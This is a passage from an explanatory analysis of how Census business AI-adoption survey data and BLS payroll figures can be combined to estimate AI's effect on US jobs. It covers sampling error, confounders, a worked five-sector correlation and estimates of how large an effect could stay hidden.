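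State figures have the same gap, because the state rates leave out businesses with locations in several states. City figures are also very noisy. CRE Daily's *AI Adoption Slows, Concentrates in US Knowledge Sectors* reports that AI use rose by 14.9 points in Tampa and fell by 8.6 points in Phoenix. Sampling error is a more likely cause of such swings than sudden changes in business practice. Most of the variation these rates would add to county data from the QCEW is noise.

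Dates are easier to match. The payroll survey covers the pay period that includes the 12th of the month, so the payroll figure for September 2026 matches the BTOS period of September 7 to 20. For a single sector, it is safer to average six BTOS periods and compare the result with three months of payroll data.

The job figures also change after publication. The BLS first reported that employers added 29,000 jobs in September 2026, then raised the figure to 60,000. Its next report, on December 4, lowered it to 3,000. Each spring's count from tax records leads to a further correction, which has averaged 0.2 percent of all jobs over the past ten years. That is about 320,000 jobs, while total employment grew by only 885,000 in the year to October 2026.

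The 2025 shutdown interrupted BLS data collection as well as BTOS. The payroll survey has figures for October 2025, but the household survey has none, and the BLS will not collect the missing data retroactively, according to the exchange operator CME Group. In October 2026, the unemployment rate among people who had last worked in the information sector was 6.4 percent, compared with 3.9 percent overall before seasonal adjustment. Without household data for October 2025, the change from a year earlier cannot be calculated.

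October 2025 is an awkward starting point even where data exist, because employment in professional and business services was at a low that month. According to monthly Bureau of Labor Statistics figures, employment in the sector grew by 269,000 from October 2025 to October 2026, but by only 213,000 when measured from November 2025.

An analyst then has to choose between levels and changes. The simplest comparison uses levels of AI use:

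Job growth in a sector = a + b × AI use rate + everything else

b is the difference in job growth that goes with one more percentage point of AI use. But software companies and restaurants differ in many lasting ways besides AI, and all of them are in "everything else". Comparing the change in job growth with the change in AI use removes whatever stays constant in each sector. However, changes in AI use are small relative to their sampling error, as the U.S. Census Bureau found for the information sector between December 2025 and May 2026. Changes in AI use also can't be measured across November 2025, because the survey question changed then.

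The lag between AI use and its effect on hiring is a guess, because the effect might appear within weeks or only after companies have reorganized their work. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (2026), a Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper, reports that about 13 years passed between the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark about the missing productivity gains from computers and a consensus that information technology had contributed significantly to growth. The current BTOS series is one year old, so it cannot be used to test lags of that length. Choosing the lag before looking at the results also matters, because trying several makes a false positive more likely. Independent tests of 12 lags, each with a 10 percent chance of a false positive, would produce at least one 72 percent of the time.

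Occupations require a third source. A research poster on the National Academies website lists BTOS results by state, sector, subsector, firm size and large metropolitan area, but not by occupation. Analysts who want to use the household survey's occupations therefore bring in AI exposure scores, which estimate how far AI could do or aid an occupation's tasks. They can also turn the scores into a figure for each sector:

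Sector exposure = sum over occupations of (share of the sector's jobs × exposure score)

Exposure scores are assigned by occupation and don't measure whether a firm uses AI, so a bookkeeper gets the same score at a firm that has automated its accounts and at one that has banned chatbots. Assigning each occupation the AI use rate of its sector accounts for use but misses differences between occupations, so a restaurant chain's bookkeepers get the same rate as its cooks.

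### An example with five sectors

The table below shows Allen's AI use rates for late 2025 alongside payroll employment over the following year. Measuring AI use near the start of the period at least avoids attributing job growth to AI that businesses adopted afterwards. The job growth percentages are calculated from the BLS report for October.

| Sector | AI use rate, late 2025 | Jobs, October 2025 | Jobs, October 2026 | Growth |
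|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 37% | 2,853,000 | 2,734,000 | −4.2% |
| Professional services | 33% | 10,754,000 | 10,881,000 | +1.2% |
| Finance and insurance | 30% | 6,738,000 | 6,641,000 | −1.4% |
| Construction | 10% (assumed) | 8,243,000 | 8,367,000 | +1.5% |
| Accommodation and food | 8% | 14,251,000 | 14,304,000 | +0.4% |

Allen gives no rate for construction, so the 10 percent is an assumption. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* places construction among the lagging sectors in the Census data, and Ramp's index also ranks it near the bottom. Any rate between 5 and 15 percent gives almost the same result.

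Across the five sectors, the correlation between AI use and job growth is −0.63. On the best-fitting line, job growth is 1.1 percentage points lower for every 10 additional percentage points of AI use, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 2.9 points lower to 0.7 points higher. The correlation is not statistically significant at the 10 percent level, because with only five sectors it would have to be stronger than about 0.8.

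Adding real estate, wholesale trade and manufacturing, where the AI use rate was about 12 percent, brings the total to eight sectors and gives a correlation of −0.65, which is just statistically significant. Without the information sector, the correlation weakens to −0.37, which is not significant. Most of the pattern therefore comes from the information sector, which has less than 2 percent of the country's jobs.

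It is unclear whether AI explains the job losses in the information sector. Telecommunications, film and sound recording, and broadcasting accounted for about 70,000 of the 119,000 jobs lost. Employment in publishing, which includes software companies, fell 2.6 percent, less than in the sector as a whole. In finance and insurance, insurers lost 90,000 jobs while securities and investment firms added 29,000. AI may have contributed to the insurers' losses, but an AI use rate for the whole sector can't show whether it did.

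Other forces affected these sectors unequally at the same time. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reported that employers were facing elevated interest rates and inflation. High interest rates hurt lenders and homebuilders more than restaurants. Many technology companies, which are among the heaviest users of AI, also hired heavily in 2021 and 2022 and have been cutting back since. Treating a correlation across sectors as the effect of AI would attribute some of those cuts to AI.

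Comparing recent job growth with earlier growth partly tests whether AI explains the changes. In broad BLS groups, the annual pace of job growth fell by about 3 percentage points in information and about 1 point in financial activities between the first nine months of 2025 and the following year. If AI were the main cause, growth should also have slowed in professional and business services. Instead, it rose by about 2 points, although the October low exaggerates the turnaround. Growth also fell by nearly a point in leisure and hospitality, where few businesses use AI.

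Causation may also run the other way. A company that is losing money may adopt AI to cut costs, and it would have shed jobs anyway. A growing company may have more cash to spend on AI, and its growth would hide any job losses that AI caused.

AI can affect employment even in sectors that hardly use it. Construction gained jobs because of nonresidential and heavy construction, while residential builders and contractors lost about 40,000. Some of the gain probably comes from building data centers. If so, AI raised employment in a sector used here as a low-AI comparison, and the gap between the sectors partly reflects the AI investment boom.

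Finally, the effect may be too small for this method to detect. The executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7 percent over three years, or a little over 0.2 percent a year. The five sectors' growth rates differ by up to 5.7 percentage points for many reasons, so an effect this small would not show up.

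## What the combined figures show about jobs

### What businesses report

Almost all businesses that use AI report that it has not changed how many people they employ. The Census Bureau added extra questions, called AI supplements, to the BTOS from December 2023 to February 2024 and again from November 2025 to February 2026. Both supplements asked how AI had affected the business's total employment in the last six months. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues published the first set of answers in *The Impact of AI on the Workforce*, and the economist Tabarrok (2026) compared them with the second in *AI and Employment*.

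| | Winter 2023–24 | Winter 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses using AI | about 5% | 18% |
| **Of those:** AI increased employment | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| AI decreased employment | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| No change | 94.6% | 95.7% |
| **Where AI took over workers' tasks:** a small number | 84.6% | 71% |
| A moderate number | 13.0% | 22% |
| A large number | 2.4% | 7.1% |

The employment figures are percentages of the businesses that use AI, not of all businesses. Bonney and colleagues state this for the first supplement. For the second, their working paper reports employment decreases at 2 percent "of firms", which could mean either group, but Tabarrok takes it to mean firms using AI. If it meant all firms, one in nine AI users would have cut jobs because of AI, rather than one in 50.

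The share of all businesses reporting staff cuts rose from about 0.13 percent to 0.36 percent, or from one in 770 to one in 280, because far more businesses counted as AI users in the second winter. This was partly due to the broader question, which also brought in lighter users, who are less likely to have changed their staffing. The fall from 2.6 to 2.0 percent in the share of AI users reporting cuts therefore doesn't mean that AI's effect on jobs has weakened. In the first supplement, the gap between increases and decreases was within sampling error.

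In the winter of 2023–24, 6.1 percent of businesses planning to use AI expected it to reduce their employment within six months, and 6.5 percent expected an increase. Two years later, the shares reporting each effect were about a third as large.

AI has changed tasks more than jobs. In the first supplement, 26.6 percent of AI users had it do work that employees used to do. Tabarrok reports that in the second, only 10 percent did, while 44 percent used it to enhance work employees already do and 11 percent used it to do something nobody had done before. The drop from 26.6 to 10 percent probably reflects a change in the question rather than a real decline, since the first supplement had a yes-or-no question about replacing tasks and the second seems to have offered a list of possible effects.

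Bonney and colleagues also report that 66 percent of users rely on AI only to augment tasks. That is higher than Tabarrok's figure of 44 percent for users that enhance work with AI at all, so both can be right only if they are percentages of different groups. The 66 percent probably excludes users that reported no effect on tasks.

Among businesses where AI takes over tasks, the share reporting that it takes over a moderate or large number nearly doubled, from 15 to 29 percent. They are still a small group, about 2 percent of all businesses, and about 13 in every 10,000 businesses report a large number.

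Tabarrok reports that 64 percent of businesses that use AI changed nothing about the business to use it, while 15 percent trained existing staff and 15 percent built new workflows. Bonney and colleagues find that job cuts are more common among businesses that use AI in more functions and invest more in adapting their operations. After accounting for those two factors, the number of tasks for which workers use AI is not significantly related to job cuts. Most businesses that use AI do so in three or fewer functions, so cuts could become more common as they expand to more. But the link between AI use and job cuts is a correlation, and Jarmin (2026) warns in a Census Bureau presentation, *The Double Whammy of AI for Official Statistics*, that it is difficult to establish AI's causal effect from BTOS.

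Yotzov and colleagues' survey of executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia produced similar results for AI's past effects. More than 90 percent of the executives saw no effect on their firm's employment over three years, and 89 percent saw none on productivity. This makes the BTOS result more convincing, because the executives are more senior than many BTOS respondents and looked back over a longer period.

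The executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent over the next three years. They also expect it to cut employment by 0.7 percent, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. US employees, asked the same question, expect AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 percent. Executives in restaurants, hotels, wholesale and retail expect larger cuts than average, although few businesses in those sectors use AI today. If these executives are right, ranking sectors by current AI use won't show where the job losses will be.

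### Studies that compare AI with job data

The investment bank Goldman Sachs links BTOS to job data most directly. Its AI Adoption Tracker compares AI use rates from BTOS with payroll growth and unemployment in narrowly defined industries. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that, in the tracker's edition of December 1, 2026, industries with higher AI use had weaker payroll growth and higher unemployment. Goldman calls the relationship statistically significant.

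Comparing narrow industries gives many more data points than comparing broad sectors, but narrow industries still differ in many ways besides AI use. The payroll comparison also leaves out manufacturing, where few businesses use AI. If manufacturers had weak job growth too, leaving them out would make the link with AI look stronger.

A year earlier, Goldman had found no relationship between AI exposure and labor market outcomes across the economy, but Fortune (2025) reported that companies that had discussed AI in connection with their workforce were cutting job openings more sharply. The effect may have grown since then, but the two results are not directly comparable because the earlier test used AI exposure and the later one used reported adoption.

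As of June 2026, Goldman estimated that AI's net drag on jobs was small, at about 11,000 a month in the affected industries. That is about 130,000 a year, or 0.08 percent of all payroll jobs. Goldman also counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, an average of about 5,000 a month. This count misses jobs that disappear when employers don't replace people who leave. It may also include jobs that companies cut to pay for AI, rather than because AI could do the work.

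AI has created jobs too. Goldman estimates that construction employment linked to data centers has grown by 319,000 since 2022 relative to the wider trend in construction. Those jobs end when the buildings are finished, and they go to different people than those who lose office jobs.

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, produced a much larger estimate. They extended the 2005–19 trend in white-collar employment to the present and compared it with the actual figure. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million expected. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to hiring that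 never happened rather than to layoffs.

The shortfall calculation does not use BTOS or any other measure of AI use, so it can show that white-collar employment is weak but not why. The researchers name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. The end of the boom is a less obvious explanation for the shortfall than for the recent fall in employment, because it should return employment to the trend, not take it 1.5 million below. But the trend is uncertain, and a different starting year would give a different shortfall.

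Goldman's estimate suggests that AI accounts for less than half of the gap. Joseph Briggs, one of its economists, puts AI's current drag at 10,000 to 15,000 jobs a month, according to the Miami Herald. Even 15,000 a month since May 2023 would total about 630,000 jobs, and the drag was presumably smaller in 2023, when few businesses used AI.

Unemployment data by occupation show a different pattern. In June 2026, former BLS commissioner Erika McEntarfer said that joblessness seemed to be rising faster in the occupations least exposed to AI, and that software developers were still gaining jobs. HRD America's *The hidden AI jobs effect in the latest labor statistics* reports that unemployment in professional occupations rose in August, though one month of household data is very noisy. This comparison uses occupations' exposure to AI rather than BTOS data on businesses' AI use. It can also miss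 young people who never found a first job in an exposed occupation, because the BLS classifies unemployed people by their last job.

### How large an effect could stay hidden

The supplement makes it possible to estimate roughly how many jobs the reported cuts involve:

Share of jobs cut = share of workers at AI-using firms × share of those firms reporting cuts × average size of a cut

The first two numbers are 32 percent and 2 percent. The Bureau did not ask how many jobs businesses cut, so the third has to be an assumption. With an average cut of 10 percent, the result is 0.32 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.00064, or about 0.06 percent of jobs. Out of about 160 million payroll jobs, that is roughly 100,000. (BTOS excludes government, so the true base is somewhat smaller.)

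The question covers six months, so the estimated cuts average about 17,000 jobs a month. The payroll survey's monthly margin of error is 122,000, about seven times as much. In December 2026, the BLS removed 78,000 jobs from its September and October figures, nearly as many as the estimated cuts for all six months.

Other assumptions give larger numbers:

| Workers at AI-using firms | Firms reporting cuts | Average cut | Jobs in six months | Jobs per month |
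|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 2% | 10% | 102,000 | 17,000 |
| 32% | 2% | 25% | 256,000 | 43,000 |
| 78% | 2% | 10% | 250,000 | 42,000 |
| 32% | 6% | 10% | 307,000 | 51,000 |
| 78% | 6% | 10% | 749,000 | 125,000 |

The 78 percent comes from the survey of executives in the Federal Reserve comparison, and the 6 percent is close to the share of businesses that expected cuts in early 2024. Only the last row, which uses both figures, exceeds the margin of error. The rows also count job cuts without subtracting job gains. About as many businesses reported that AI had increased their employment as reported that it had reduced it, so the net effect could be close to zero.

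A small effect would become easier to see if it lasted. A loss of 17,000 jobs a month would exceed 600,000 in three years, about twice the average yearly correction to the payroll figures. But it would look like slightly slower job growth, which can have many causes. Goldman Sachs' *How will AI affect the US labor market* attributes the hiring slowdown in the second half of 2025 to uncertainty about tariffs and a sharp fall in immigration.

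### Slow diffusion or hidden losses

The simplest reading of these figures is that AI has had little effect on jobs because it is spreading slowly. Goldschlag, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, pointed out in late 2025 that no sector's AI use rate was expected to rise by even ten percentage points in six months. Earlier technologies took decades to spread. Electric motors supplied 9 percent of the horsepower in American factories in 1909 and 53 percent twenty years later, and the share of employed adults using computers at work rose from 24.6 percent in 1984 to 49.8 percent in 1997.

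The BLS also assumes gradual change in its ten-year employment projections, so they are weak evidence that change will be gradual.

AI use among businesses is still low, but the comparison with computers shows that it is spreading quickly by historical standards. Computers took 13 years to go from 24.6 percent of workers to about half. The AI use rate among businesses was also 24.6 percent in early October 2026, and if it keeps up its recent pace in log-odds, it will reach half in a little over two years. The computer figure counts workers and the AI figure counts businesses, but the gap is too wide for that difference to explain all of it. AI use is also higher among workers than among businesses. CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* reports Census data from August 2026 in which about 55 percent of workers use AI on the job. Most businesses have changed little about how they work,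 which is a stronger argument for gradual effects on jobs than the pace of adoption.

Those who suspect larger effects rightly argue that the supplement misses people whom businesses never hired. A manager who leaves a vacancy unfilled may well answer that AI had no effect on total employment, especially if the number of staff stayed the same. But payroll data do reflect missing hires, and Goldman's estimate from industry data is still only 10,000 to 15,000 jobs a month.

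The timing of the hiring slump also counts against the AI explanation. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes research showing that job postings fell more in AI-exposed occupations, but the fall began in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Rising interest rates fit that date better, but they explain what has happened since less completely. Irwin and Brown report that in industries with widespread AI use, the entry-level share of postings was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–26 average in the year to June 2026, while it hardly changed in the broader economy. Higher interest rates could reduce all hiring in an industry without changing the entry-level share, although employers may also cut junior hiring first when money is tight.

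The evidence is strongest for an effect on young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used monthly records through September 2025 from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider, rather than BTOS or BLS data. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations fell 16 percent relative to less exposed occupations, while employment of experienced workers held steady. The study controls for shocks to each firm, so a company-wide hiring freeze should not produce this result. The decline remains when technology firms are excluded, and it is concentrated in occupations where AI automates work rather than assisting with it.

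A Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), finds a similar pattern among new college graduates. For those with the most AI-exposed majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13 percent, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, considers this stronger evidence of AI's role but notes that the technology industry's hiring correction may still explain some of the decline.

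High youth unemployment alone is much weaker evidence, because young people usually have higher unemployment than older workers. The Miami Herald cites a rate of 8.3 percent for Generation Z in June 2026, twice the national rate. The relevant comparison is between young people in exposed occupations and other young people.

An effect limited to young workers or a few occupations could easily be too small to see in national totals. A 16 percent decline in a group with 1 percent of all jobs would reduce total employment by only 0.16 percent. The same applies to call centers, where US employment is 39 percent below its trend, according to the staffing company Kelly Education's briefing on Goldman's research. The AI supplement cannot show whether such an effect exists, because the Bureau asked businesses about their total employment, not which workers they hired. A business that replaced two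 trainees with two experienced people would correctly report no change.

There is less evidence that counting firms understates the importance of large companies. Large firms do raise the share of workers at businesses that use AI. But in the first supplement, firms reporting cuts made up 2.6 percent of AI-using firms and only 1.2 percent of employment at those firms. Tabarrok finds that weighting by employment makes little difference in the second supplement either, and that answers were similar across firm sizes.

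Answers from large firms may be less reliable. In the first supplement, 8 percent of firms using AI did not know whether it had taken over workers' tasks, but those firms accounted for 37 percent of employment at AI users. A respondent who doesn't know that is unlikely to know whether AI affected hiring. Executives at large firms expect bigger job losses over the next three years than those at small firms, so results for the two groups could diverge later.

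The supplement is also out of date. Its last answers came in February 2026 and covered the previous six months, and the AI use rate has since risen from about 18 to 25 percent. In Goldman's latest analysis, economist Sarah Dong wrote that AI's effect on the labor market had become "increasingly visible in recent months" (Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*). In October, a Goldman memo described effects spreading from technology to finance, telecommunications and administrative services.

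Layoffs have not increased in the same way. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted a record 38,579 announced job cuts that employers blamed on AI in May 2026, but only 1,265 in October. That decline may not last. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (2026), also by Lichtenberg, reports Briggs's finding that companies have historically waited for downturns to lay off workers whose jobs were automated. If they do so again, a recession could bring job losses that no one would have predicted from the supplement or the current payroll figures.
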